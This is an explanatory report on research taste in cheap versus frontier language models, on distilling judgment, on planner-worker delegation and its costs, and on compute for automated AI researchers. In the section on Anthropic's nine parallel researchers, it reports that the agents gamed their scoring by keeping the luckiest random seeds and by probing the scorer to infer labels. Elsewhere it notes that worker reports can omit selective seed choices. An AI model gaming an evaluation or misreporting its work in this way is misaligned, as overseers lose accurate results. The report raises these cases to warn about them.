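If even frontier models have little research taste, a developer loses little by using cheap ones. TASTE and InnovationEval suggest that frontier models do lack it, since most could barely judge proposals and none invented a method as good as the human one. People would then have to choose the projects, whichever model did the work. Anthropic argues that research could still speed up a great deal, because each person would spend their time setting directions for far more work than before.

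Taste may instead be just starting to appear in the best models, in which case it may be one of the last skills to reach cheaper models. Anthropic suggests that AI systems may learn taste the way they learned to explain jokes, after failing at it for a time. The results on predicting experiments fit this pattern, since the leading models had useful judgment, the weaker ones had much less, and extra reasoning helped only the leading models.

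Each view is probably right about a different kind of decision. A team chooses a new project only occasionally, so people can keep making that choice. But it decides which idea or experiment to try next many times a day, and those decisions determine how it spends its experiment compute. Frontier models already seem to have an advantage in these frequent decisions, and a cheap model working alone would waste the most compute on them.

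The weak point in this argument is that the clearest gaps are between models from different companies or generations. TASTE compared three models from one family, but none scored better than chance. A better test would be to give GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna the ideas that Bansal and colleagues collected. The dataset is public and the results are already known, so this would take only a few hundred predictions per model and no new training runs.

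## Whether research judgement can be trained into a small model

If small models lack research judgement, a developer can try to teach it to them. The obvious method is distillation, in which the developer records a frontier model's decisions over thousands of experiments and trains the small model to make the same ones.

There are good reasons to doubt that a small model can learn research judgement from a frontier model's research logs. Much of an expert's skill is tacit knowledge, which the expert can use but cannot fully put into words, and a log leaves most of it out. Suppose a training run stalls and the frontier model lowers the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step changes the model being trained. The log records that change, but not the other explanations the frontier model thought unlikely, or what a test of one of them would have found. A small model trained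 on the log may learn to lower the learning rate whenever a run stalls, even when the real cause is corrupted data.

The student may also copy the teacher's style before its substance, because the phrasing recurs in every example while the reason for a particular choice may come up only once. The student doesn't get practice at recovering from its own mistakes either, because a teacher that drops weak ideas early never demonstrates how to notice, three days into a project, that the project depends on a weak idea.

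A developer that distills its own frontier model can use that model's written reasoning, which may mention rejected options, and can have it score the smaller model's own attempts. But neither shows what the rejected experiments would have found.

### What the early imitation models copied

In 2023, several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Paid raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But training on ChatGPT's answers did not improve the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and programming, and adding more answers did not help. In one example, an imitation model explained a reinforcement learning method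 with ChatGPT's layout and confident tone, but the content was completely wrong.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Training a model on about 6,000 synthetic factual questions with ChatGPT's answers brought it close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that kind.

Distillation has improved a great deal since then. Student models now start out far more capable and learn from checked, worked solutions, and the gains in competition mathematics described earlier are in ability, not just style. But a program can check each mathematics answer in seconds, while a research decision can't be checked until someone runs the experiment.

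### Treating judgment as prediction

The case for training judgment is that choosing an experiment well requires predicting what will work, and every finished run shows whether a prediction was right. A student model trained on these results does not need an expert to copy, and it could end up better than any available teacher. *TasteVal* (2026) adds that a researcher who can predict a result need not run the experiment, which saves compute for uncertain cases.

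Wen, Si and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (June 2025). They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules, and had language models predict which method did better on most of the benchmarks used to compare them. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair included at least one method published after the training data cutoff of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

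With a tool for searching older papers, GPT-4.1 picked the better of two research ideas 51.9% of the time, and 77% of the time after fine-tuning on the 6,000 results. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better idea whichever order the two were shown in, so a model that guessed at random each time would score about 25%. By this measure, GPT-4.1 already had some judgment before fine-tuning, although Wen and colleagues describe models without fine-tuning as no better than chance.

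They also compared the system with 25 human experts on 45 pairs about language models. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%), but 45 pairs are too few to show how large the system's advantage is. On 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right, a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in twelve.

GPT-4.1 is not a small model, and the same training raised the older and weaker GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the necessary reasoning ability and knowledge of recent research. Their results left unclear whether a small model could learn research judgement.

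### Small models that beat GPT-5

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (May 2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan tried to train research judgement into models with 8 billion parameters. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboard results for language tasks and kept 869 for testing. Given a research goal and two ideas, the model predicts which idea will score higher. A prediction counts as correct only if the model also picks the right idea when the two are presented in the opposite order.

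| Model | Language tasks | Other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on results | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on explanations from papers, then results | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on results | 56.5% | 31.2% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 61.1% | 46.0% | not reported |

After training on results, Qwen3-8B beat GPT-5 by 16 points on language tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, with the same size and training, finished behind GPT-5, so the choice of starting model matters a lot. GPT-5 is also an old baseline, and the leading late-2026 models that Bansal and colleagues tested had useful judgement without special training.

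The lead shrank in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, where the best version of Qwen3-8B was only three points ahead of GPT-5. It did better on Wen and colleagues' pairs, scoring 67.5%, compared with 51.4% for an untrained GPT-4.1 with paper search. So the small model learned something that carries over to other machine learning papers, but much of its advantage was specific to the field it trained on.

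To test imitation directly, Mule and colleagues also had GPT-5 explain its choices on 2,125 pairs, kept the 1,369 pairs where it chose correctly, and trained Qwen3-8B on those explanations. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 25.3% to 25.5%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1%. Reinforcement learning on results then raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 68.9%.

With reinforcement learning on results alone, the model reached 72.7% accuracy but stopped giving coherent reasons. Imitation had taught the student to write explanations, but nearly all of its accuracy came from training on results. The comparison is not quite fair, because the student had far fewer pairs for imitation than for training on results. But Wen and colleagues found something similar when they trained GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning from cases it had judged correctly. It scored 48%, compared with 77% after training on results alone.

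Specialized training helps even smaller models with more routine predictions. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 logged runs of machine learning programs. The model reads a program and predicts what it will print, including error messages and the final score. On new programs for the 17 tasks in its training data, it was correct 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models without this training. On three new tasks, the figures were 53.3% and 42.1%, so here too, much of the advantage was limited to the tasks used in training.

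### From choosing an idea to proposing one

In all of these tests, the model judges something it is given. Proposing an idea is harder, and Zhong and colleagues found that AI agents fall short more in what they propose than in what they read.

Published work may also make the judging too easy. Researchers seldom publish a method that lost to its baseline, so a model could do well by identifying which idea was the paper's own. Wen and colleagues checked for such shortcuts and found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. Across 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialized methods, the system averaged 81.3% when the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it did not. Shortcuts explain some of its success, but not most of it. A bigger limitation of the data is that published papers contain few of the many failed ideas recorded in a developer's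 own logs.

The quality of the available ideas also limits how much better judgement can help. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter model propose 15 changes at each step of a research task and pick one to run. Careful picking raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 matches the best published result. Running small pilot experiments before picking raised it to 0.729. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the one with the best validation score, which is perfect picking by that measure, raised it only to 0.748. That closed about a fifth of the gap to the best published results, and the rest would have to come from better proposals or a better way of searching.

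One way to get better proposals is to train a judge and then reward a second model for ideas the judge rates highly. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models as judges to pick the more cited of two papers from the same field and year. Their 30-billion-parameter judge reached 82.7% accuracy, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. They then used a 4-billion-parameter judge to train a proposer, and a panel of three large models rated the trained proposer's ideas above those of the original model 81.5% of the time.

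That result is weaker than it looks. When Tong and colleagues used a judge with no citation training, the new proposer still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement did not depend on what the judge had learned about citations. They also never tested any of the ideas in experiments, so the proposer may have learned to make ideas sound important.

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to suggest changes to the way small language models are trained. Testing every suggestion during its training would have cost too much, so they rewarded it according to GPT-6 Sol's predictions of how much each suggestion would help. GPT-6 Sol based its predictions on the results of 100 real experiments, and the researchers ran 100 more during training to correct its predictions. They then tested Qwen3.8-27B's suggestions with real training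 runs on tasks it had not seen.

The table shows results for standard language models. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A negative gain means the suggestions made prediction worse on average.

| Proposer | Average gain | Harmful suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 70.4% |
| Trained to imitate 300 past suggestions | −12.19 | 71.5% |
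| Trained to imitate only the successful ones | −22.95 | 66.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, shown 300 past results | 6.15 | 29.6% |
| Trained on predicted results | 17.06 | 39.2% |

This is the best evidence so far that a cheap model can learn to propose experiments, not just judge them. The trained proposer also did well on a family of models left out of its training. Imitation, however, made the proposer worse on average, even when it copied only suggestions that had worked, probably because a change that helps one model can hurt another.

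The trained model's lead over GPT-6 Sol is less secure than it looks from the averages. When Sol could see the 300 past results, the trained model beat it in only 51.7% of the test situations, so the higher average came from a few larger gains. The researchers used the flagship, GPT-6 Astra, only to write the code for each experiment and did not test it as a proposer. The tests also covered only single suggestions for small models, not long research projects.

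### Whether taste goes out of date

Even if training works, it may not work for long. Researchers build up taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and they lose it as the field moves on to methods they have no experience with. In this respect taste resembles a machine that wears out and needs continual investment. A simple version of the argument is

taste next month = (1 − d) × taste now + g × new experiments

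where d is the share of taste that goes stale each month and g is the taste gained from each new experiment. Taste then settles at g × (experiments per month) / d. If the field starts moving twice as fast, d doubles, and the developer needs twice as many new experiments to keep taste at the same level. A student that a developer distills once and never retrains gets steadily worse. The formula is only a sketch, because taste has no natural unit, but it shows why one round of training may not be enough.

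Lin and colleagues saw something like this within a single training run. In one version, the judge had only its original 100 results. It ranked 72% of pairs of suggestions correctly early on but only 37% by the end, which is worse than guessing. The field had not changed in that time, but the proposer had moved toward ideas that the old results did not cover, and training favored the ones the judge overrated. For example, the judge wrongly predicted that a certain change to the optimizer would help one model, and that change's share of the suggestions for that model grew from 30% to 79%. In the main version, the researchers ran some of the suggestions the judge rated highest and gave it the results, and the share fell to 8%.

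Experience with one kind of training may not carry over to another. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) presents a 2-billion-parameter model that learned from past runs to predict how a training run will continue. It did well overall on pre-training and fine-tuning runs, but on reinforcement learning runs it did worse than assuming the score would stay at its last value.

The reply is that a developer with thousands of automated researchers gets new experiments all the time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much records of past experiments help models predict the results of new ones. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, averaging about 65 GPU-hours each, and asked models to rank new experiments by expected result, with and without past records in the prompt.

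The comparison in one setting covered 13 models. Without the developer's records, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from −0.36 to 0.62, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. With the records, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest model without them, Claude Opus 5. For this kind of prediction, a cheap model with the records may be better than a frontier model without them, although a frontier model could use the records too.

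Taste partly carries over to new settings, at least among the small pre-training experiments that Wang and colleagues used to test this. In a search over eight rounds of experiments, records from the same setting raised the final gain by 15.8%, and records from four other settings raised it by 11.6%.

A developer could thus keep a cheap model current by updating its prompt instead of retraining it. This is quicker, but the model has to process the records again each time and may learn less from them. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, showing the untrained Qwen model 300 results raised its average gain to 4.04, compared with 17.06 after training.

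The reply is convincing for small, frequent experiments. It is weaker for frontier-scale training runs, which even the largest developers rarely carry out, and for new methods, which have no records at first.

### A procedure for training judgment

These results suggest using imitation for working habits and results for predictions. A developer could proceed as follows.

1. **Imitate habits.** Use the frontier model's logs to teach the cheap model to repeat borderline tests with more seeds, and to look for a bug before it rejects an idea. These habits are visible in the logs and useful in most experiments.
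2. **Record predictions and results.** Before each run, have the agent list the options it considered and predict how each would turn out. Keep the failures. Also run a small random sample of the rejected options, because otherwise the logs never show whether the agent was right to reject them.
3. **Train on the results.** Teach the cheap model to predict what happened, not what the frontier model thought would happen. Then use those predictions to train it to propose experiments.
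4. **Refresh the data.** Regularly run the proposals that the predictor rates highest, add the results, and train again. Do this sooner when the team takes up a new kind of training.

People or the frontier model should keep choosing which problems to work on. The results of those choices take too long to arrive for a small model to be trained on them, and citations are a poor substitute.

To check whether the student has learned more than style, the developer should hold back a few hundred pairs of experiments that finished after the training data ended. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points. Before and after training, the developer should measure the student's accuracy on these pairs and ask reviewers how convincing its explanations are. If the explanations become more convincing but accuracy does not improve, the student has copied the teacher's style, as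 the 2023 imitation models did.

A second check is to rewrite the losing idea in each pair in the frontier model's style, without changing its content. If the student switches to the losing idea, it is responding to the wording. Mule and colleagues ran a similar test by rewording the winning ideas, and their trained models' accuracy barely changed.

A model can predict accurately and still give unreliable explanations. The version of Qwen3-8B that did best outside language tasks sometimes gave as its reason that one idea was more recent, even when neither description included a date. A team using such a model to choose experiments should rely on the model's record of correct predictions and give its stated reasons little weight.

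## Dividing the work between a frontier planner and cheap workers

A developer may not need to train research judgement into a cheap model if a frontier model can supply the judgement while cheap models do the rest of the work. The four main ways to combine them differ in which model controls the task and when the frontier model is used.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a new training recipe scores lower than the old one, and a team wants to know why. In a planner-worker system, the frontier model acts as the planner. It lists the possible causes and writes a brief for each worker, such as "Check whether both runs used the same data." Each worker sees only its brief, runs its own commands and sends back a report. The planner reads the reports and decides what to check next.

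*AutoRL* (2026) describes RSI-Master, an AI research system in which workers explore, separate reviewers check their evidence, and a graph stores the record of experiments. In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) built a programming system that combines expensive and cheap models. GPT-6.1 Sol plans and changes the code, while Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on one workstation chip, searches the code, reproduces bugs and runs tests. On 50 long programming tasks, the pair solved 29, as many as Sol alone, while the cost of using Sol fell from $2.11 to $0.70 per task. Qwen alone solved only 5 of 30 such tasks.

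In an adviser system, the cheap model controls the work, investigating the lower score itself and calling the frontier model when it gets stuck. *EdgeWise* (2026) tested a similar split on long coding tasks, with a 9-billion-parameter model taking most steps and GPT-5.5 taking a few. A few calls to GPT-5.5 could be enough for strong results if they came at the right steps. Timing the calls is hard because a model that has misread a result has no signal that it needs help.

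The stronger model can also take over the job completely. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna start fixing real software bugs, then switched to Sol at preset points, whether or not Luna was stuck. The table covers tasks that Luna had not finished by the switch.

| Arrangement | Bugs fixed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Luna alone | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Sol continues with Luna's full record | 67.5% | $0.36 |
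| Sol continues with only Luna's code changes | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Sol discards Luna's work and restarts | 83.7% | $0.51 |
| Sol alone | 83.7% | $0.47 |

Given Luna's full record, Sol closed only 36% of the gap between the two models. It did much better without the record, probably because Luna's mistakes had misled it. Among Claude models, Opus 4.7 was more successful and cost less when it restarted than when it continued from Haiku 4.5's full record. A cheap model that is stuck should therefore ask a narrow question or give up the task rather than pass on its full record.

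A router picks one model for each task. RouteLLM (2025) learns from preference data which model should answer each question. SWE-Router (2026) lets a cheap model start a programming task, then uses the partial attempt to decide whether to let that model continue or have an expensive model start again. Routing is difficult in research because a task's difficulty often becomes clear only late. For example, a request to explain a lower score looks the same whether the cause is a typo or a flaw in the whole recipe.

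Models are also poor at judging in advance what a task needs. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked models to choose one of four planning styles for each task. The models did worse than if they had used the best single style every time. Gu and Lin avoid the problem by routing calls by role, with all planner calls going to the frontier model and all worker calls to the cheap one.

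In a filter system, cheap models each propose a cause and a test for it, and a strong judge picks the few tests worth running. The closest AI research example is the system from the last section, where Foster and colleagues had a model propose 15 changes and pick one to run, without using a stronger model as the judge. Quick checks can come before the judge. *AutoRL* describes a system called ImproveAnyTask that tries each script on a little real data and a short training run before starting full training.

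*Dr. MAS* (2026) gives some evidence that the judge is a good role for the stronger model. Its search system used a 7-billion-parameter model to check the work of two 3-billion-parameter models. The system performed almost as well as one with the larger model in all three roles, at 41.8% lower cost. But these models are tiny, and a search answer is easier to check than a research idea.

### What a mixture costs

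If the planner writes a share f of all the tokens, the average price per token is

average price = f × planner's price + (1 − f) × worker's price

GPT-5.6 launched at $30 per million output tokens for Sol and $6 for Luna. If Sol writes 10% of a team's output tokens and Luna writes the rest, the average price is 0.1 × $30 + 0.9 × $6 = $8.40 per million, or 28% of the price of using Sol alone. No split can bring the price below 20% of Sol's, because that is the price of using Luna alone.

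These prices soon changed. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced a cut in Luna's price to $1.20 on 30 July. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists a promotional price of $20 for Sol from 21 August.

| Output prices | Sol writes 10% | Sol writes 30% | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch: Sol $30, Luna $6 | $8.40 (3.6 times cheaper) | $13.20 (2.3 times) | 5 times |
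| 30 July: Sol $30, Luna $1.20 | $4.08 (7.4 times) | $9.84 (3.0 times) | 25 times |
| 21 August: Sol $20, Luna $1.20 | $3.08 (6.5 times) | $6.84 (2.9 times) | 17 times |

Sol accounts for 10% of the tokens but 74% of the bill at the 30 July prices. Halving Sol's output would therefore save much more than lowering Luna's price further.

The calculation assumes that the team writes no more tokens in total than Sol would alone. At launch prices, a team that wrote 3.6 times as many would save nothing. The calculation also leaves out the cost of reading. An agent rereads its whole context at every step, so a long log in the planner's context adds to the cost of every later step. Having a worker read the log and return a paragraph avoids most of that cost. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the model carrying out a plan typically cost six times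 as much per task as the model that wrote it, mainly because it read so much.

Only part of Gu and Lin's savings came from cheaper tokens. They gave Sol a short instruction to delegate investigation and testing, make the code changes itself and take as few steps of its own as possible. With this instruction, the cost fell to 60% of the original even when the workers were also Sol. Replacing those workers with the Qwen model cut spending on Sol to 33% of the original cost. The total is 38% if the developer pays market prices for Qwen.

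Delegation saved more money on longer tasks. On tasks that took Sol fewer than 25 calls alone, delegation typically cut the cost to about 60% of that of using Sol alone, but one in nine of these tasks became more expensive. On tasks of more than 200 calls, the cost fell to about a quarter. Delegation saved less when Claude Opus 5.5 was the planner, cutting the cost only to 69%, because Opus already took far fewer steps than Sol. Delegation also took longer, with a median of 38 minutes per long task compared with 25 for Sol alone.

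Dividing the work between models doesn't reduce the cost of experiments. In METR's speedrun test, where most of the money went to experiments, a 3.6-fold cut in model costs would have made most runs only 7–22% cheaper.

### Where the strong model matters most

If a developer can afford only one strong model in a team, *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) suggests making it the planner. The benchmark tested pairs of models on 84 office tasks, such as updating a payment or finding a meeting. The planner split each task into smaller ones, and the executor (the worker) used tools to do them. The table shows the share of tasks completed by two pairs of models: GPT-5 mini with the weaker GPT-5 nano, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash.

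| Planner | Executor | GPT-5 pair | Gemini pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Stronger | 70% | 64% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 72% | 41% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 49% | 34% |
| Weaker | Weaker | 58% | 30% |

A weak planner did more harm than a weak executor in both model families. A weak executor made no clear difference in the GPT-5 pair but lowered the Gemini pair's score by 23 points. The planner also needed a memory of earlier steps much more than the executor did.

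These models are more than a year old, and office errands are much simpler than research. *Planner Matters!* (2026) reached a similar conclusion when it enlarged one part of an agent team at a time, but it also used older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Results from newer tests are less uniform. Jiang and colleagues measured how much a better planner and a better executor each improved a team's performance in five fields. With small open models, a better planner added 29 points on medical records tasks and a better executor added only 3. On questions about financial documents, a better executor added 34 points, while a better planner slightly lowered the score. In programming, only the planner mattered with small open models, but both roles mattered about equally with stronger commercial models.

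Research contains both kinds of work. Choosing which experiment to run depends on the planner, but tracing a bug through long logs may be closer to the financial task, where a weak executor is the bottleneck. Luna's poor results on long documents are a particular concern for tracing bugs this way.

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test. Teams with GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead and Luna as the workers had to rebuild a working program without its source code. When Luna workers explored how the program behaved and Sol wrote the code, the team achieved 47.5% of the improvement that an all-Sol team made over Sol alone, for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna workers wrote the code, the team cost more than Sol alone and did worse.

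Samway and colleagues call the workers that explore "planners", but Sol still made the decisions, so their result does not contradict Dong and colleagues' result. Both favor keeping the strong model in charge. According to the newer one, writing difficult code may also need the strong model, while gathering information often does not.

OpenAI suggests a somewhat different split: Sol settles the uncertain points and writes the plan, and Luna makes well-specified changes and runs the tests. The two positions are compatible if the changes are in fact well specified. In the rebuilding test, much of the difficulty was in working out what the program should do. On a smaller set of 16 tasks that supplied the code's structure in advance, teams gained most from delegating the code-writing, but that result does not show that cheap models can write the code.

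Teams do not always save money. Samway and colleagues' all-Sol teams did better than Sol alone but cost three to seven times as much. OpenAI offers a similar trade-off with its "ultra" setting, which runs four agents in parallel by default and raised Sol's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 88.8% to 91.9%. Cheap workers reduce the cost of such gains. A 17-agent mixed team came within 1.4 points of a five-agent all-Sol team and cost 70% less.

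### Anthropic's nine parallel researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, from Anthropic's project on weak models supervising stronger ones, shows how much of a real AI research problem people can delegate to models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel, and people did the planner's job. The project tests dividing the work between a planner and workers, but it doesn't test how much money cheap workers would save, because Opus 4.6 is not a cheap model.

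The researchers set the problem and the scoring rule, and gave each agent a different, loosely worded starting direction. The agents did the research, from proposing hypotheses to deciding what to try next. Each worked in its own isolated environment, but they shared findings on a forum and exchanged code.

When nine agents started without different starting directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own answers. They improved more slowly and finished with a lower score than agents that had them. A planner that sends the same open question to many copies of one model may therefore get the same idea several times.

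In earlier development runs, the agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps than with no set procedure, and much worse when they had to start from specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded reasonable but failed. Cheap workers may need more detailed instructions, since Gu and Lin's workers succeeded with narrow briefs. But nobody has repeated Anthropic's experiment with a cheap model.

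The agents also found ways to cheat. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. When the researchers tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anyone who delegates research should therefore keep a final test that the workers cannot query.

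### How delegation fails

The most damaging mistake in a planner-worker system is to record a worker's bug as a failed idea, because the planner may see only the conclusion and tell every other worker to avoid the method. Weaker models made the same mistake in Prime Intellect's speedrun. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes an agent that ran out of memory and concluded that its method "doesn't scale". After the agent replaced an unnecessary step that stored a huge matrix, the method clearly beat the baseline. A rejection is suspect if it follows a crash, rests on a single run or comes without the error message.

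Code that runs correctly can also give a misleading result about the idea it tests. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write several programs for each idea on small prediction tasks. Accuracy typically varied by about one percentage point between programs for the same idea. In one setup, the programs the researchers selected for their high scores beat the baseline by 0.48 points on new data, but fresh programs for the same ideas beat it by only 0.10. A few tasks accounted for much of this difference. Still, a planner should ask a second worker to implement a promising or borderline idea from scratch before judging the idea. Cheap workers make this affordable when the experiment is small.

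A worker's summary can omit information the planner needs. For example, a worker might report that a change improved the score without mentioning that it tried ten seeds and kept the best, so the planner can't correct for that selection. Gu and Lin limit reports to 150 words but ask for file paths, line numbers and exact error messages, which the planner can check. In their search system, a program also checks each quotation against its source document. If the planner keeps reopening files that a worker has already summarized, the reports are probably leaving out too much.

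Sol, the stronger model, had trouble working from Luna's full record, so longer reports from workers are not necessarily better. But the cheaper Luna did benefit from Sol's full record. In Ganz and colleagues' test, Luna fixed 81.0% of bugs when it continued from that record and 75.4% when it had only Sol's code changes. So a planner should explain its reasoning to workers, while workers should mostly send back facts.

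Workers may also fail to follow the plan. Oota and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B write plans for fixing software bugs and then follow them. It completed the steps in order for 22% of plans with four or five steps, and for 6% of plans with eight to ten. Software that enforced the plan's structure raised the success rate from 36% to 44%. Planners can make mistakes too. In Samway and colleagues' test, a planner that kept working while its workers ran sometimes finished the task before their reports arrived. Telling the planner to collect every report before finishing fixed this.

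Finally, checking can cost more than delegation saves. Suppose the planner could do a step itself for s dollars. A worker does it for w, checking costs c, and the worker fails with probability q, in which case the planner redoes the step. If the check catches every failure, delegation saves money only when

w + c < (1 − q) × s

A step might cost $1.00 with the planner, or $0.20 with a worker plus $0.30 to check the result. If the planner redoes the steps the worker fails, delegation saves 20% when the worker fails 30% of the time and nothing when it fails half the time. Undetected failures make delegation less worthwhile, especially when they lead to more experiments.

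The model that checks plans also has to be capable enough. Jiang and colleagues added a model that reviewed plans before another model carried them out. When GPT-5.4 checked plans from GLM-5.1, a weaker planner, the team's score rose to 83.8%, above the 80.4% of the best team without a checker. When GLM-5.1 checked GPT-5.4's plans instead, the score fell to 75.3%. A cheap model is therefore a poor choice for checking a frontier model's plans, though it can still run tests on the resulting code.

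### Which research steps to delegate

A step is a good one to delegate when checking its result takes much less work than producing it, and when a mistake will not affect later decisions without being noticed.

| Research step | Who should do it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a training run | A simple program, with a model on call | Alerts for crashes and unusual losses |
| Searching code, logs and papers | Cheap workers | Exact quotations and line numbers |
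| Reproducing bugs and running tests | Cheap workers | Rerun the command |
| Making well-specified code changes | Cheap workers, if tests exist | Tests that the worker cannot edit |
| Writing code for a new method | Frontier model | A second implementation |
| Rejecting an idea or explaining a surprise | Frontier model | Original logs, not only summaries |
| Choosing the problem and the scoring rule | People, with the frontier model's help | A final test the workers cannot query |

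Some steps need no model. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) uses ordinary process checks to monitor training, which takes up more than 90% of the time in a typical cycle, and calls a model only before and after. These checks use no tokens, but they can show only that a job is still running, not that it is learning anything useful. A few numerical alarms would catch some unproductive runs, which the planner could then assign a worker to investigate.

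Writing experiment code is the hardest step to assign. It can use a lot of tokens, so moving it to a cheap model could save a lot of money, but a hidden bug can make a good idea look bad. A developer could start by delegating changes to existing, well-tested code and have the frontier model redo a random sample of them. If the cheap model's version and the frontier model's version lead to different conclusions more often than two frontier versions do, the cheap model should not write that kind of code.

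## Counting how many automated researchers the compute can run

A developer that pairs a frontier planner with workers that need less compute has to know how many copies of each its chips can run. The basic calculation divides inference compute by the compute needed to run one automated researcher, but both numbers are uncertain. Estimates for the first AI systems to match human experts range from about 20,000 human equivalents to several hundred million.

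The most detailed public calculation comes from AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. In its *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimates how many chips the leading AI company will have, what share of them will run AI researchers, and how many copies that share can support. The method works for any chip and model, so readers who doubt the forecast can substitute their own numbers.

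### From a company's chips to a research budget

Dean measures compute in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In the forecast, the world's supply grows from 10 million units in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company uses an average of 7 million in the first quarter of 2027 and 15 million in the last.

Running research agents takes 6% of that compute, up from 1% in 2024. This comes to 7 million × 6% = 420,000 H100 equivalents in the first quarter, which Dean rounds to 400,000, and about 1 million in the last quarter.

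The share of the company's compute that runs agents stays at 6% because running more agents would leave less for experiments, which already take 35% by the end of 2027. Even so, each copy would have only about three H100 equivalents for its experiments at the start of the year and nine at the end. Dean calls this breakdown a best guess.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues for a lower share. It assumes that only about 10% of a lab's compute goes to experiments and that any AI researchers would have to run on that same 10%. On those assumptions, a lab should run no AI researchers if their ideas are no better than the best human's. This argument is reasonable for agents that propose ideas but weaker for agents that debug, because fixing a bug can save more experiment compute than the agent used.

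### Why copies trade off against speed

To write one token, a chip has to move the model's parameters from its memory to its processors. It also has to move the copy's key-value cache, a record of the text that copy has processed so far. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move this data, often limits how fast a model writes.

Copies that run together on the same chips form a batch. They share each pass over the parameters, but every copy needs its own cache. So

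tokens per second for each copy = memory bandwidth / (size of parameters + copies in batch × cache per copy)

Dean's example uses 1,000 specialized chips of a kind the company might build by 2027. Each has the computing power of 100 H100s, 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB per second. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 TB when stored at half a byte each.

The company puts the whole model on every chip to run as many copies as possible. Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches. A copy with 20,000 tokens of text needs a cache of 25 gigabytes (GB), so each chip can run 440 copies, and 1,000 chips can run 440,000. Each step moves 5 + 11 = 16 TB, so each copy writes 720 / 16 = 45 tokens a second.

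To run copies as fast as practical, the company spreads the model over a group of ten chips and runs only ten copies on each group. The ten chips together move 7,200 TB per second, and each step requires moving about 5.3 TB, so each copy generates about 1,350 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips form 100 groups, which run 1,000 copies in total.

| Chips per group | Copies per group | Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
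|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| 4 | 300 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The middle row matches Dean's forecast for the first quarter of 2027. With 4,000 chips, the company would run 300,000 copies, each at 230 tokens a second, about 20 times the speed of human thought.

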